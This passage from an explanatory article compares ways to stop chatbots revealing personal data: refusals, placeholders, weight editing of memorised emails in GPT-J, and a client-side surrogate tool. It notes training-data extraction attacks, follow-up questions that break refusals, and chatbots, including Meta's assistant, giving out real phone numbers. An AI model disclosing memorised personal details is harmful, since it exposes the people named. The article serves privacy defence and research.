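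|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | No |
| Placeholder, such as [PHONE] | No | No |
| Reserved value | It could mislead but not reach anyone | Only from people who do not know the reserved range |
| Unlabeled substitute | Yes, both | Yes, until repeated questions expose it |
| Labeled substitute | Yes, if someone copies it without the label | Only if real values get the same label |
| Outside layer | Rarely, if it restores the real values | Yes, from the chatbot's operator |

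Chatbots already commonly refuse requests for personal information. When Novak asked five chatbots for his phone number in May 2026, only ChatGPT gave one. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused, although Perplexity gave his username on the messaging app Signal. This was one journalist's test, and it does not show whether the four that refused had memorised the number.

A model trained to refuse can stop refusing when asked a follow-up question. Gu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained it to say "I don't know". It refused 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% both at first and after a follow-up. Their own method, ReVa, pushes the model's internal activations toward those it has when it refuses. This raised the share refused both times to 45%, and to 63% when they combined it with a different unlearning method. They did not test personal data.

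Placeholders can work much better than the "dummy" result in the Enron test suggests. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) edited GPT-J's weights so that the model would output "mail@domain.com" after the text preceding a memorised email address, and "phone_number" after the text preceding a phone number. Their software estimates how much each layer contributes to the memorised output, then changes each layer in proportion.

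They report that the edit reduced successful extractions from 2,655 to 5 when they prompted the model with its own training text. The detailed counts before the edit add up to only 2,179, and the difference of 476 matches one of the email results, so they probably counted that result twice. Even with the lower total, the reduction is more than 99%. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed at 48%, and its predictions on other text became only slightly worse.

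This method needs the training text and a list of what the model has memorised. Ruzzetti and colleagues left repeated questions about the same item to future work. Their placeholder for email addresses is also slightly risky because it uses domain.com, which belongs to a real company, instead of the reserved example.com.

The two placeholder experiments used different models and attacks, but the gap between their results suggests that how a developer changes the model can matter more than whether the new answer looks real.

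### Swapping values outside the model

Jathanna's tool, SurrogateShield, is an outside layer of this kind. It runs on the user's computer and leaves the chatbot unchanged. If the chatbot's reply begins "Dear Ashley Wise", the tool replaces the substitute name with the user's own.

To restore a name, the software first looks for the whole surrogate. It looks for part of the surrogate, such as "Ashley", and then for near matches only if the whole surrogate is missing, because these searches could change an unrelated phrase such as "Ashley County". The software also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with surrogates for the chatbot, so that it does not send the original details with a follow-up question.

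Jathanna tested it in June 2026 on 1,124 questions written by a language model and compared it with Presidio, which replaced personal details with labels.

| | SurrogateShield | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers found, for the 11 types both tools cover | 99.2% | 92.9% |
| Similarity of the altered question to the original | 94.9% | 81.6% |
| Original values an attacker recovered, out of 196 | 0 | 3 |

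Jathanna reports that no real value reached the chatbot word for word and that the software restored every surrogate. The detector's recall was still slightly below 100%, possibly because a partly detected value counts as a miss. The detector's settings were also chosen using the test questions, so it may do worse on new ones.

The similarity score compares the questions, not the chatbot's answers, so it does not directly measure whether users got better help. The attack result is also weaker than it looks, because the attacker was a small language model, Claude Haiku, and a difference of three recoveries in 196 could easily be chance.

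Some surrogates are statistically related to the values they replace, although Jathanna argues that they are not and that even a much stronger model therefore could not recover the originals. For example, the tool's small changes to house numbers leave an attacker with at most 14 candidates. The rest of the question may also identify the user, just as a patient's story can identify the patient.

An outside layer provides several conditions that a public chatbot lacks. A separate detector with measured recall finds the identifiers, ordinary software draws the surrogates, and the user knows about the replacement. Only the chatbot receives false details, not the person reading its answer. For a user who wants help with a letter or a medical question, this layer is a better use of invented values than training the model to answer with them.

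However, SurrogateShield protects only what the user types, not what the model has memorised about other people. To protect those people, the provider would need a similar detector on the chatbot's output. A filter that blocked every phone number would have stopped Meta's assistant from giving out the executive's number, but it would also have blocked the train company's real helpline. The provider could instead allow only numbers it had checked against an official source, such as the company's website. That would let the helpline through without requiring the model to invent anything.
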